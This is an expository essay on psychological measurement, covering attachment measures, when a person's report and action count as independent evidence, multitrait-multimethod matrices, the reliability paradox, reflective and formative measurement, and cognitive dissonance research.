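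Mary Main helped develop a questionnaire that closely followed the questions and scoring system of the Adult Attachment Interview. The researchers hoped it would be a quick substitute for the interview in large samples, but after years of work they gave up because the results didn't hold up among students at Berkeley and Leiden. Main knew the interview as well as anyone, so the questionnaire probably didn't fail because it asked about the wrong things. The failure suggests that people can't directly report what the interview picks up, but it doesn't show that their answers about relationships are wrong.

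Shaver and colleagues defend the second explanation. The interview concerns a person's state of mind about their parents, and researchers have validated it mainly by predicting how that person's child behaves. The questionnaires concern romantic partners, and they predict behaviour in adult relationships, such as how much people disclose about themselves and whether they turn to others under stress. A badly distorted measure shouldn't predict such behaviour. Both states of mind may have roots in childhood, so some overlap is likely, but other things also affect each one separately.

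They also complain that many of the early comparisons had too few participants, matched up different kinds of avoidance, or contained statistical errors. Sorting people into a few categories also discards much of the detail in their scores. In their own study of 138 mothers, they compared the coders' separate ratings with the questionnaire answers. The two overlapped mainly in how comfortable women were with depending on others and having others depend on them, which fits their theory. However, the analyses were largely exploratory, and the coders used more than 20 rating scales. Comparing 20 of these with three questionnaire scores produces 60 correlations, of which about three would pass the usual test of significance by chance.

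Roisman and colleagues provide more direct support, though from a small sample of 50 engaged couples. The interview and the questionnaire predicted somewhat different aspects of how the couples got on, and the differences fit the theories' predictions. If the questionnaire were just a worse version of the interview, it should have predicted the same things less well.

Making both measures about the same relationship is one test of the second explanation. Petrowski and colleagues gave 286 people, about half of them patients with panic disorder or agoraphobia, the interview and a questionnaire about their current attachment to their mother. The correlation was 0.26. Haydon and colleagues also found more overlap when a questionnaire concerned specific parents. So some of the original gap probably came from comparing answers about partners with memories of parents. But 0.26 is less than half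 of 0.59, so the difference in topic doesn't explain all of it.

The rest might come from the difference between conscious and unconscious states, since many researchers think the interview detects what people can't or won't say about themselves. Petrowski and colleagues' participants also took an Implicit Association Test, which measures whether people sort words faster when their mother is paired with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones. It is supposed to detect associations that people aren't aware of. If awareness were the main difference between the interview and the questionnaire, this test should have correlated more strongly with the interview. The correlations were 0.13 with the interview and 0.27 with the questionnaire.

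A simpler reading is that the questionnaire and the word-sorting test both measure how positively people regard their mothers, which the interview deliberately sets aside. A man who laughs about his mother's cruelty and dislikes her intensely can still be classed as secure in the interview. This reading favours two constructs over one, although people classed as dismissing may still give misleading answers to questionnaires. Observing them under stress would help to test this. If they say they are comfortable relying on their partners but avoid them when frightened or ill, the questionnaire is wrong about what it is meant to measure.

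The low correlation alone doesn't show that. A woman can say truthfully that she is comfortable depending on her husband and also give a contradictory account of her mother. To treat that account as evidence against what she said about her husband, a researcher would need a reason to think that both come from the same working model.

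## When a report and an action count as separate evidence

Ann's friend can combine what Ann says with what she does by multiplying the two likelihood ratios, but only if the remark and the action are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether Ann believes the ice will hold, neither one helps us predict the other. Among people who believe it will hold, those who say so must be just as likely to cross as those who keep quiet. The same must be true among people who don't believe it.

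### Multiplying the ratios

Suppose that this time Ann says "It will hold" and then crosses. As before, 90% of believers and 30% of other people would make the remark, so its likelihood ratio is 3. But the water is now deeper and colder, and fewer doubters would risk it. If 60% of believers and 10% of other people would cross, the crossing has a likelihood ratio of 6. Starting from even odds, the friend calculates

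1 × 3 × 6 = 18

which means odds of 18 to 1, or a probability of about 0.95. In a group of 100 believers and 100 other people, 60 believers would cross, and 54 of them would also make the remark. Ten of the others would cross, and 3 of them would make the remark. So 54 of the 57 people who do both are believers.

Now suppose that Ann crosses in silence, and her friend asks her on the far bank what she had thought of the ice. Ann answers that she thought it would hold, but she says this only because she has just crossed. Anyone who had crossed would say the same, whatever they believed when they set out, so her answer adds no evidence about her belief beyond the crossing itself. Of the people who crossed, 60 believed the ice would hold and 10 did not, so the odds that Ann believed it are 6 to 1, a probability of about 0.86.

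Many cases fall between these two. Some people who distrust the ice might boast about it and then feel that they have to cross. If 6 of the 10 doubters who crossed had boasted first, instead of 3, the odds would be 54 to 6, or 9 to 1. The remark alone would still have a ratio of 3 and the crossing alone a ratio of 6, so the friend couldn't discover the problem by studying each of them separately. She would need to know how often people make the remark among those who cross:

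combined ratio = ratio for the crossing × P(remark | crossing, belief) / P(remark | crossing, no belief)

The last fraction is 0.9/0.3 = 3 if the two are independent, 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 with the boasters, and 1/1 = 1 if everyone who crosses makes the remark.

Dependence can also make the combined evidence stronger. If most doubters who boast have already decided to take the path, perhaps only 1 of the 10 doubters who cross will have boasted. The fraction is then 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the combined ratio is 54.

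### What ties two measures together

The boasters cross because they want to look consistent. Research participants may feel the same pressure if a charity collector approaches them in the corridor after they fill in a questionnaire about generosity. A report and an action can also agree because something else influenced both. If Ann has been drinking, she may be readier both to say the ice is safe and to walk on it, whatever she believes.

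Researchers sometimes create the dependence themselves by building one measure from another, as may have happened with the scoring rules for the first attachment interviews. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, analysed a study in which trainee clinical psychologists rated themselves and their teammates, and staff members then rated the trainees after seeing those ratings. Staff and teammate ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.71, while teammate and self-ratings correlated at only 0.46. The staff had a great deal of other evidence, so they may have judged well, but their agreement with the teammates is not fully separate evidence.

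Two measures can also share wording. Mazza, Smyth and colleagues (2021), in *Correlation Database of 60 Cross-Disciplinary Surveys and Cognitive Tasks Assessing Self-Regulation*, found a correlation of 0.88 between two scales of adventurousness from different questionnaires. One asks, "Would you enjoy water skiing?" and the other asks people whether they agree that they "would enjoy water skiing". Someone with a particular fear of water will score lower on both. A researcher who treated the scores as two separate signs of a cautious character would count that fear twice.

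### Campbell and Fiske's table

With only two scores, a researcher can't tell whether they agree because of the construct or because of the way they were obtained. Campbell and Fiske's solution is to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and look at all the correlations together. They call the result a multitrait-multimethod matrix. One of their examples comes from a study of 57 people's attitudes towards their fathers and bosses, which researchers measured with an interview and with a checklist of descriptive words:

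| | Father, interview | Boss, interview | Father, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boss, interview | 0.64 | | |
| Father, checklist | 0.40 | 0.08 | |
| Boss, checklist | 0.19 | −0.10 | 0.23 |

Campbell and Fiske apply four tests to such a table. First, two measures of the same attitude should correlate. The two measures of attitudes to fathers do, at 0.40, but those of attitudes to bosses do not, at −0.10. Second, that correlation should be higher than any correlation between different attitudes measured in different ways. The correlations between different attitudes are 0.19 and 0.08, so the father measures pass this test too.

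The correlation between two measures of the same attitude should also be stronger than the correlation between different attitudes measured in the same way. The father measures do worse on this test, because the interview scores for fathers and bosses correlate at 0.64. Finally, the attitudes should relate to one another in the same way whichever method a researcher uses. The study also measured attitudes to peers, which correlated most strongly with attitudes to bosses in both the interview and the checklist. But this pattern disappeared when one attitude came from the interview and the other from the checklist.

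The other correlations suggest that much of the 0.64 correlation came from the interview. Perhaps people who were warm or guarded with the interviewer sounded that way about everyone. Psychologists call this shared method variance, meaning differences in people's scores that come from the method of measurement rather than from what researchers wanted to measure. A researcher who had only the interviews might have concluded that people have a general attitude to authority.

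A fairly high correlation between different methods can also mislead. In another of Campbell and Fiske's examples, peers rated the intelligence and effort of 166 people, and researchers also had objective measures of both. The ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.46 with measured intelligence, but they correlated just as strongly with measured effort, even though the two objective measures hardly correlated with each other (0.10). The peers may have been rating how good a student or colleague someone seemed overall, rather than intelligence specifically.

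The choice of method can therefore make different traits look alike or make one trait look like two. In *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation*, a recent study of German primary-school children, scores on an inhibition test correlated at only 0.11 with parents' ratings of how well their children controlled their impulses. Correlations were stronger between different traits measured by the same method. The inhibition scores correlated at 0.33 with scores on a test of mental flexibility, and the parents' ratings of impulse control correlated at −0.45 with their ratings of their children's anger.

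Campbell and Fiske regard independence as a matter of degree. Agreement between two measures that are as similar as possible shows reliability (how consistently the method gives the same answer), while agreement between two that are as different as possible is evidence of validity (how well they measure the intended trait).

### How weakly reports and tasks agree

Questionnaires and behavioural tasks are about as different as psychological measures get, so agreement between them should be especially convincing, but their results tend to correlate only weakly. *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?* (Dang, King and Inzlicht, 2020) cites average correlations between 0 and 0.20 for self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, risk preference and creativity.

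Mazza and colleagues gave 522 adults 23 questionnaires and 37 tasks, all meant to measure some part of self-regulation, which took each person about ten hours. Across 9,108 pairs of questionnaire and task scores, the average correlation was 0.049, ignoring minus signs, and the largest was 0.271. If the questionnaire and task scores were unrelated, chance would still produce an average of about 0.035 in a sample this size. The questionnaire scores correlated with one another at 0.202 on average, and the task scores at 0.087.

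Many of those pairs combine skills and habits that nobody would expect to be related. But correlations were also close to zero where a link seemed likely. For example, people who said they generally act without stopping to think took about as long as everyone else to plan their moves in the Tower of London puzzle (a correlation of −0.023).

An older review by Duckworth and Kern, *A meta analysis of the convergent validity of self control measures* (2011), gives a higher average correlation, 0.27, from 282 samples. However, that figure includes agreement between questionnaires. Correlations were weakest for tasks of executive function, the mental control people use to plan and resist distraction.

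If two measures both reflect a belief, they should correlate in a group where some people have the belief and others don't, even if nothing else connects them. A correlation near zero is therefore not a sign of conditional independence. Among the 200 people at the pond, the remark and the crossing correlate at 0.32 if they are conditionally independent. A correlation of 0.05 would suggest that at least one of them was a much poorer guide to the belief than its likelihood ratio implied.

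A low correlation between what people say and what they do might also mean that the group was too uniform. Among 100 people who all believed that the ice would hold, saying so and walking across it wouldn't correlate at all, though each would still be good evidence of what a stranger believed.

### Noisy scores and the reliability paradox

Random error also weakens correlations. The formula for the highest likely correlation between two measures of a single construct, which applied earlier to the attachment interview and questionnaires, is a special case of a more general one:

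observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Suppose that people's real self-control as a questionnaire measures it and as a task measures it correlate at 0.50. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.90 and the task has one of 0.40, a researcher should expect to observe

0.50 × √(0.90 × 0.40) = 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30

This effect is called attenuation, and it changes how we should read Campbell and Fiske's table. The checklist scores for fathers had a reliability of only 0.24, so they shouldn't correlate above about 0.49 with anything. Their correlation of 0.40 with the interview is therefore stronger than it looks.

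The tasks that work best in experiments are often unreliable. In the Stroop task, people name the colour a word is printed in, and nearly everyone is slower when the word "red" appears in green than when it appears in red. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) notes that one large project replicated this effect in every attempt. But *Reliability and statistical power* explains that when researchers measure the size of the effect twice in the same people, the two results often correlate poorly.

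Both facts have the same cause. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people:

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

Suppose conflicting words slow people by 100 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 20 between people's true slowdowns and 30 for measurement error. The reliability is then 400 / (400 + 900), or 0.31. If the standard deviation between people were 60, it would be 3,600 / (3,600 + 900), or 0.80. The first task would be better for showing that the effect exists, and the second for finding out which people are most easily distracted. The average slowdown is 2.8 times the spread of the scores in the first task, compared with 1.5 times in the second. Psychologists designed the Stroop task to show the effect and later used it to compare people.

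*Clarifying the reliability paradox*, a 2025 article, argues that poor reliability, which weakens correlations, also shrinks differences between groups, such as patients and healthy people.

Researchers can reduce the error by giving people more trials or testing them on more occasions. If one session has a reliability of 0.40, the average of four should have a reliability of about 0.73, as long as the errors are unrelated. The correlation of 0.30 in the example would then rise to about 0.40. They can also redesign the tasks. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports versions that measured individual differences reliably in fewer than 100 trials, partly by making people process the conflicting information.

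A task that is poor at ranking people can still detect changes within one person. Dang and colleagues describe a study that tested people repeatedly during their daily lives. People were more likely to snack in the hour after they did worse than usual at holding back a response, but those who did worse in general didn't snack more than others.

### Different questions under one name

Unreliability can't account for the whole gap. If the questionnaires and tasks in Mazza and colleagues' study were as unreliable as those in the worked example, correcting for unreliability would divide the average correlation by 0.60, raising it only from 0.049 to about 0.08. Dang and colleagues add that some reliable behavioural measures still hardly correlate with self-reports.

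Questionnaires and tasks may measure different things. *Why Self-Report Measures of Self-Control and Inhibition Tasks Do Not Substantially Correlate* (Wennerhold and Friese, 2020) points out that questionnaires ask how people typically behave, while tasks tell them to do their best. Someone who can ignore a distracting word for ten minutes in a laboratory may still spend most evenings on the sofa. Questionnaires also ask people to sum up many occasions and temptations, while a task usually records one session and one impulse, such as the urge to read a word, which may have little to do with the urge to eat cake.

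According to Dang and colleagues, narcissists and people with similar traits report much less empathy than others, but do just as well on reliable tests of it. They seem able to empathise but not inclined to. If so, the questionnaire and the test are both accurate, and correcting for random error wouldn't make their results agree.

Even the format of a test can produce a gap. Payne, Burkley and Stokes (2008), in *Why Do Implicit and Explicit Attitude Tests Diverge?*, showed 75 students a Black or White man's face for a tenth of a second, followed by a Chinese character. The students rated how pleasant the character was and tried to ignore the face. People tend to transfer their feelings about the face to the character, so the ratings are an indirect, or "implicit", measure of their racial attitudes. In another round, the students rated the face and ignored the character. They also filled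 in two ordinary questionnaires about race.

The two questionnaires correlated at 0.68, and the direct ratings of the faces correlated with the indirect ratings of the characters at 0.64. Both kinds of rating correlated with the questionnaires at only about 0.25. The correlations therefore depended more on how similar the tests were than on whether they were direct. Many psychologists would have taken the low correlation between the indirect ratings and the questionnaires as a sign that people have separate conscious and automatic attitudes, but the direct ratings, which were open statements of opinion, correlated with the questionnaires about as weakly.

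Correcting for random error, using the reliabilities that Payne and colleagues report, raises the 0.64 to about 0.91 but raises the correlation between the indirect ratings and one of the questionnaires only from 0.25 to 0.34. Most of that gap is systematic, perhaps because reacting to a face differs from judging a statement about integration. A shared format could also have inflated the 0.64, so Payne and colleagues ran a further study with several traits and methods to rule this out.

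How closely test results match self-reports also depends on the topic. The Implicit Association Test, the word-sorting test that attachment researchers used to measure attitudes to mothers, often agrees poorly with what people say about race. But *What moderates implicit explicit consistency* reports a correlation of 0.86 between the test and self-reports for attitudes to George Bush and Al Gore in 2000. Voters differed widely about the two candidates, and most had little reason to hide their views.

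### Which measure to trust

Psychologists often treat a low correlation between a self-report and a behavioural measure as evidence against the self-report. Haeffel and Howard searched 24 textbooks for examples of validation and found 15 that paired a self-report with another kind of measure. All 15 used the other measure to test the self-report. They object that this assumes the behavioural measure is accurate, when a low correlation shows only that the two measures disagree.

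Baumeister and colleagues are the best-known advocates of watching what people do. They reviewed 38 studies in one issue of a leading journal, and the closest any came to observing behaviour was having participants choose which of two people would interview them. In their count of 304 studies, about half of those from 1966 included some behaviour, but the share fell sharply by 1986 and kept falling. They worry that what people say they have done or will do often differs from what they actually do.

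Baumeister and colleagues also criticize computer tasks, because the speed at which someone presses a key is a poor substitute for seeing how they treat a person they might be prejudiced against. They aren't arguing that such tasks should replace questionnaires, so the weak correlations between the two are little evidence of whether their advice is good.

Tasks have an advantage over questionnaires because they depend less on people's insight into themselves and their wish to make a good impression, as *The measurement of self-regulation in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study* notes. Implicit measures became popular partly for these reasons, but *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures* (Corneille and Gawronski, 2024) argues that the supposed benefits are mostly mistaken. People can predict their own implicit scores fairly well, so the tests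 don't seem to reveal attitudes that are hidden from the people who have them (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025, *Self-report measures outperform implicit tools in assessing thoughts and feelings*). Implicit scores also change with the social setting, as self-reports do. Self-reports are more reliable and better at predicting behaviour, including spontaneous behaviour.

Unstable scores could still be accurate if attitudes themselves are unstable. Jost (2019) argues in *The IAT Is Dead, Long Live the IAT* that attitudes depend on context, and that critics wrongly compare the IAT to a measure of something like height. David Moreau similarly objected to Corneille and Gawronski that stability matters only when researchers want to measure something stable. Corneille and Gawronski agree in their *Reply to 'Temporal stability in measurements matters only for stable constructs'* (2025), but say that researchers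 usually want implicit scores to predict later behaviour, and that self-reports can measure passing states as well.

Jost's point is reasonable, but it doesn't validate a score that changes for no apparent reason. To tell a changing attitude from noise, researchers would have to show that scores move predictably with the context. Dang and colleagues also raise a simpler possible explanation for the Implicit Association Test's weak agreement with self-reports about race, which is that the test mostly reflects the same attitudes but measures differences between people badly. Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) similarly finds no strong evidence for two distinct kinds of attitude after accounting for shared method variance.

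Corneille and Gawronski's conclusion covers only implicit measures, not every task that records performance. Their argument also gives no reason to prefer a questionnaire to watching Ann cross a real pond.

Haeffel and Howard suggest settling such disputes by comparing both the self-report and the behavioural measure with an index built from several other measures, such as a role play, an expert's rating and the account of someone close to the person. They say that in dozens of such studies, many of them by Howard and his colleagues, self-reports almost always did better. This method is much fairer than judging one measure by the other, but the index has to be independent of both. A husband may call his wife assertive because she often tells him that she is, and his account would then favour her questionnaire only because both repeat what she says about herself.

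The same difficulty affects the best evidence from Mazza and colleagues' participants. In *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019) found that questionnaires predicted these people's life outcomes modestly well, while tasks mostly didn't. But the participants reported the outcomes themselves, and someone who plays down their impulsiveness may also play down their drinking. The questionnaires also sometimes overlapped with the questions about outcomes. One scale that correlated at 0.51 with how often people had six or more drinks included the statement "Keeping the drinks full is the key to a good party". Blood tests or medical records would make a fairer comparison, since the way a person answers questions couldn't affect them.

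## Which way causation runs between a belief and its measure

A remark can be good evidence of a belief even if the belief didn't cause it. If bold people tend both to trust ice and to talk confidently, Ann's remark should make her friend think it more likely that Ann trusts the ice, even if boldness alone made her speak. Her friend can learn this without knowing what caused the remark, but anyone who wants to explain or change what people say and do has to know which way causation runs.

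### Five causal structures

Psychologists usually assume that a construct causes its measures, which they then call reflective. Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, gives the example of employees' sense of autonomy, which affects how they respond to items like "Making my own decisions". The equation for a reflective measure is

xᵢ = λᵢξ + δᵢ

where xᵢ is a person's score on item i, ξ is the construct, λᵢ (the "loading") is how strongly the construct affects that score, and δᵢ is error. Employees who gain autonomy should score higher on every item.

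With formative measures, the scores combine to produce the construct:

η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + γ₃x₃ + ζ

Here η is the construct, each γ is the weight of one score, and ζ covers anything else that contributes. The standard example is socioeconomic status, which researchers build from income, education and occupation. Reflective measures of one construct should correlate, because they share a cause. Formative measures don't have to, since a professor can have a lot of education and a low income and still have a socioeconomic status.

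Edwards and Bagozzi add that either kind of effect can pass through an intermediate state and that a third factor can cause both the construct and the score, a structure they call spurious.

| Structure | Order of causes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective | Construct → score | A sense of autonomy raises scores on "Making my own decisions" |
| Formative | Scores → construct | Income, education and occupation form social status |
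| Indirect reflective | Construct → another state → score | Dissatisfaction makes people want to leave, which raises scores on "I frequently think of quitting my job" |
| Indirect formative | Scores → another state → construct | Supportive incidents add up to social support, which affects depression |
| Spurious | Third factor → construct and score | Major events disrupt someone's life and also raise their score on a checklist of such events |

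One questionnaire can include both causes and effects of the attitude it measures. Edwards and Bagozzi discuss a popular 15-item measure of how committed people are to their employer. One item is about having values similar to the organisation's, which is probably a cause of commitment. Another is about praising the organisation to friends, which is probably an effect. Researchers routinely treat all 15 items as direct effects of a single attitude.

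### Why correlations don't settle the structure

Suppose researchers ask Ann's neighbours how sure they are that the ice will hold, offer them a bet on it, and record how far out they walk. In this invented example, the answers correlate with the bets at 0.48 and with the distances at 0.42, and the bets correlate with the distances at 0.56.

A reflective structure fits these figures exactly. Two measures of one construct should correlate at the product of their loadings, if all the scores are in standard units and the errors are unrelated. Loadings of 0.6 for the answers, 0.8 for the bets and 0.7 for the distances therefore give

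0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

The same loadings fit whether the construct is people's belief about the ice or their boldness, so they don't show that the belief caused all three scores. Boldness might also affect what people believe about the ice. If the construct is boldness and that effect has a strength of 0.5, the belief correlates with the three measures at only 0.30, 0.40 and 0.35, and changing people's minds about the ice wouldn't change what they say, bet or do. A formative structure fits too, because it takes the correlations between the scores as given and doesn't try to explain them.

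Collecting more correlations doesn't always help to distinguish between models. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, note that a model with five continuous factors and a model with six types of person can imply exactly the same correlations. Judging from the correlations alone, the "Big Five" personality traits could therefore be six personality types.

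VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, similarly argues that a single-construct model may fit a questionnaire well whether the construct affects people's lives or only the individual items do. But the two possibilities lead to different predictions. If all the causal effects run through the construct, anything that changes it should change each measure in proportion to that measure's loading, and each measure should predict later outcomes in the same proportion. News that the ice is 20 centimetres thick should then raise the neighbours' answers, bets and distances in the ratio 6 to 8 to 7.

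VanderWeele applies this reasoning to a study of 76,362 nurses that measured "social integration" by adding up four scores, for attending religious services, taking part in community groups, having close friends and being married. Over about 22 years, the nurses in the top quarter developed coronary heart disease at a rate 21% lower than those in the bottom quarter. When the researchers looked at the four parts separately, only attending services more than once a week showed a clear link, with a rate 18% lower, and other differences between frequent worshippers and everyone else may explain even that. The estimates for the other three parts were close to zero. The results therefore don't support telling lonely patients to make more friends to prevent heart disease, as a doctor might if they took the 21% difference as the effect of social integration.

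A well-known questionnaire on life satisfaction has the same problem. Four of its five items predict how long people live, but there is effectively no evidence that the fifth ("If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing") does. According to VanderWeele, researchers who care equally about all five items can still average them to see whether a treatment makes people more satisfied, but they would be wrong to assume that the average must represent a single cause.

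### Explaining an act by a belief inferred from it

For one thing to cause another, Edwards and Bagozzi require that the two be distinct and correlated, that the cause come first, and that there be no better rival explanation. Formative measures have trouble meeting the requirement of distinctness. If social status is just a combination of income, education and occupation, then a high income is part of high status rather than a cause of it.

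Edwards and Bagozzi treated formative measurement as a workable option in 2000, but by 2011 Edwards had decided that researchers should abandon it. He argues that the approach confuses scores with the things they record. The income a person reports on a survey may be wrong, and if a typing error adds a zero to it, the person's status doesn't rise. If status is separate from income, the person's actual income affects status and also causes the reported figure, which is the spurious structure in the table. If status isn't separate, Edwards says, researchers should drop it from their models and study income, education and occupation directly.

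Dispositionalists about belief face a version of this problem. If Ann's doubt about the ice partly consists in her walking round it, the doubt can't cause the walk in the ordinary way.

More often, the belief and the act are distinct, but the act is the only evidence for the belief. The act then can't also be evidence that the belief explains it. Suppose Ann's friend sees her go round the pond, infers that she doubts the ice, and then uses that doubt to explain why she went round. The explanation may be true, but giving it doesn't give the friend any more reason to believe it. If Ann had crossed, her friend could have explained that just as easily by saying that she trusted the ice.

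Borsboom and colleagues see the same danger in psychological measurement generally. Researchers can rarely identify a construct except through the scores it is meant to explain, so "circularity looms". They can avoid this by using the inferred belief to predict something else. If Ann doubts the ice, she should also turn down a bet on it and call back a child who runs out onto it. If she does both, her doubt explains two things besides the one her friend inferred it from.

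Predictions like these count as evidence only if they could fail. The ethologist Robert Hinde, in a passage that Waters and colleagues quoted in 2002, objected that attachment researchers had added properties to the internal working model as new findings needed explaining. If a child's model explains why she goes to her mother, and a property added later explains why she sometimes doesn't, no behaviour could count against the model. This objection doesn't apply to the link between parents' interviews and their babies' behaviour, which could easily have failed to appear in new samples. But that link doesn't support every property that theorists have given the model.

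### Learning one's attitudes from one's own acts

Ann may sometimes infer her own beliefs from her behaviour, just as an observer can. According to self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in 1967, people who are unsure of their own attitudes work them out from what they have done and the circumstances in which they did it.

Bem was reinterpreting a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith. Participants did some very boring tasks, and the experimenters then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next person that the tasks were interesting. Later, everyone rated how enjoyable the tasks had been on a scale from −5 to +5. *Cognitive Dissonance*, a textbook chapter, gives an average of −0.45 for a control group and +1.35 for the people who received $1. The people who received $20 rated the tasks about as low as the control group did. So participants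 agreed more with the lie when they had less money as an excuse for telling it.

Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their attitudes. Someone who misleads a stranger for $1 can't tell himself that he did it for the money, as he could for $20, so he relieves his discomfort by deciding that the tasks weren't so bad. Bem's account doesn't require discomfort. An observer who heard a man praise the tasks for $1 would conclude that he probably meant it, and the man draws the same conclusion about himself.

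In both accounts, the act comes first and changes the attitude. They differ only in what happens between the act and the change, so the ratings alone can't show which account is right.

Bem's theory holds that people judge their own attitudes as an observer would, so one way to separate it from other explanations is to see whether observers reach the same conclusions as the people they watch. Calder, Ross and Insko (1973), in *Attitude Change and Attitude Attribution*, put 108 women in a similar situation, while a partner watched each speaker and guessed how much she had enjoyed the dull task. Smaller payments led speakers to like the task more only when they had chosen to lie and the lie had bad consequences. The observers' guesses followed the speakers' ratings very closely, which fits Bem's theory. However, the observers thought the speakers with the most choice enjoyed the task least.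 Bem's theory predicts the opposite, because praise that nobody has to give is better evidence of what the speaker thinks.

*Dissonance and the pill* (Zanna and Cooper, 1974) tested whether people who argue against their own opinion change their minds because doing so makes them uncomfortable. In the study, 77 male students took a pill, supposedly for another purpose, and then wrote an essay against their own opinion. Some had a real choice about writing it and others had little. The pill did nothing, but the researchers told some students that it would make them tense and others that it would relax them. If discomfort drives the change, a student who can blame his discomfort on the pill has less need to change his mind.

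*Dissonance and the pill* reports that the usual effect of free choice almost disappeared among students who expected the pill to make them tense, and was larger among those who expected it to relax them. Self-perception theory gives no obvious reason why the pill should matter, so the result favoured dissonance theory. It also supports part of Bem's account, because the students apparently had to work out why they felt tense, and many got it wrong.

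The evidence now looks weaker. For *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), Vaidis and Sleegers led 39 laboratories that tested 4,898 people. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, students who wrote in favour of higher tuition fees came to view them more favourably than students who wrote about something neutral. But those who had a choice about the essay changed no more than those who didn't.

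*When replication fails* (Sleegers, 2024) explains that choice should matter under dissonance theory because people who freely argue against their own views should feel more discomfort. It should also matter under Bem's theory, because an essay that someone had to write is weak evidence of what they think. Zanna and Cooper found that a pill could remove or strengthen the effect of choice, but they had only about 13 students in each of six conditions, and a study more than 60 times as large did not find an effect of choice. The claim that acting can change an attitude has held up better than either explanation of how it does so. A simpler possibility is that students had to think of reasons for higher fees to write in favour of them, and some found those reasons convincing.

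### Interpreting oneself

The philosopher Peter Carruthers goes further than Bem and holds that people never have direct access to their own beliefs and other attitudes, even when they are sure of them. They find out what they think by interpreting themselves, with the same ability they use to understand other people. But they have much more evidence than an outsider, including feelings, mental images and the sentences that run through their heads.

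Carruthers's view that people know their own minds by interpreting evidence is hard to test, because people have evidence about themselves that observers lack. Morris and colleagues found that people knew the weights behind their own choices better than observers did, which looks like privileged access. But Carruthers can reply that these people were interpreting better evidence, since an observer could see which home someone chose but not the disappointment they felt on reading about its kitchen. A clearer test would give the observer the same evidence, which is rarely possible when some of it is a feeling.

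If Carruthers is right, beliefs can still cause reports, but only indirectly. Ann's belief about the ice makes her picture herself safely on the far bank. She takes this image as a sign that she trusts the ice, so she says that it will hold. In Edwards and Bagozzi's terms, her remark is an indirect reflective measure of her belief, and she can misreport the belief if she misinterprets the image.

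What Ann interprets also matters. If her friend asks about the ice only after Ann has crossed, Ann's answer is new evidence when she bases it on the image, but not when she infers it from having crossed.

### Questions that create the attitude

A question can change an attitude as well as record it, an effect psychologists call reactivity. Edwards and Bagozzi cite a 1988 paper by Jack Feldman and John Lynch on how people form attitudes and beliefs in response to measurement. If Ann had no opinion about the ice until her friend asked, the question produced her belief.

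Edwards and Bagozzi argue that this doesn't reverse the usual order, in which the construct causes the measure, because a measure is a score and not the question that produced it. The friend's question leads Ann to form a belief, and the belief leads her to say "yes". The belief still comes before the score, so the score is still a reflective measure of it.

The reply is correct that Ann's "yes" can accurately measure what she believes now. But she may not have believed it a minute earlier, so we can't use her answer to explain why she crossed the pond last week.

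An early answer can also influence later ones. If researchers ask Ann whether the ice will hold and then whether she plans to cross it, she may base the second answer on the first. The two answers will then agree partly because the researchers asked the questions together. Feldman and Lynch called this "self-generated validity". The same could happen with a language model, since its answer to one question becomes part of the input for the next.

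Events during measurement can change the score without changing the attitude. In one study of hospital employees, small gifts such as cookies raised their job satisfaction scores. Edwards and Bagozzi treat this as a change in the score alone, since the employees presumably already knew roughly how they felt about their jobs. But a researcher who saw only the scores couldn't tell whether the cookies had cheered people up for a moment or made them like their jobs more. Asking again a week later would help, though the second interview might have effects of its own.

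A score can change people's beliefs if they are told their score. Experimenters have given participants made-up scores to see whether this changes how the participants think of themselves. Edwards and Bagozzi point out that the experimenters still need a second score to show that the belief has changed, and have to assume that the belief caused the second score.

### Causes between people and causes within a person

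Even if differences in a construct cause differences in scores between people, it doesn't follow that the construct causes any one person's score. Borsboom and colleagues illustrate this with Einstein. An intelligence model can support the claim that Einstein scores higher than another man because Einstein is more intelligent. The claim that Einstein's intelligence caused his answers is about what happened inside Einstein, and the usual data don't by themselves support it because they come from testing many people once each.

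In one example, Einstein takes a test item that asks for the next number in the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He might read the numbers, try out some rules, notice that each number is the sum of the two before it, and write 13. His eyesight, memory and a moment of insight all play a part. Intelligence doesn't appear as a further step, and somebody equally intelligent might have solved the problem differently.

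With height, by comparison, making a person taller has the same effect on their reach as replacing them with someone taller. If Einstein had been taller, he could have reached a higher shelf, and we could have tested this by giving him platform shoes. Borsboom and colleagues accept that some psychological constructs may work like this, and they suggest mood and anxiety as candidates, but researchers have to show it in each case. In one set of simulations, the structure behind the answers differed from person to person, with a single factor for one imaginary person and two or more for another. A simple model with one or two factors still fitted everyone's pooled answers from a single occasion very well, even though it was wrong about most of the individuals.

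The same could be true at the pond. Suppose 50 villagers have always trusted the ice and always cross it, while 50 have never trusted it and always go round. Belief and route correlate perfectly, but no villager has ever changed their mind, so nobody has seen whether that would change their route. Perhaps each family teaches its children both a route and a matching opinion of the ice.

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that a cause can't operate only at the level of differences between people. *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) sets out the argument and replies to it. Weinberger relies on Judea Pearl's theory of causation, in which one thing causes another if intervening to change the first would change the second. If changing a construct would change the scores in a population, it must change them in some part of that population. Weinberger concludes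 that it must therefore change the score of at least one person.

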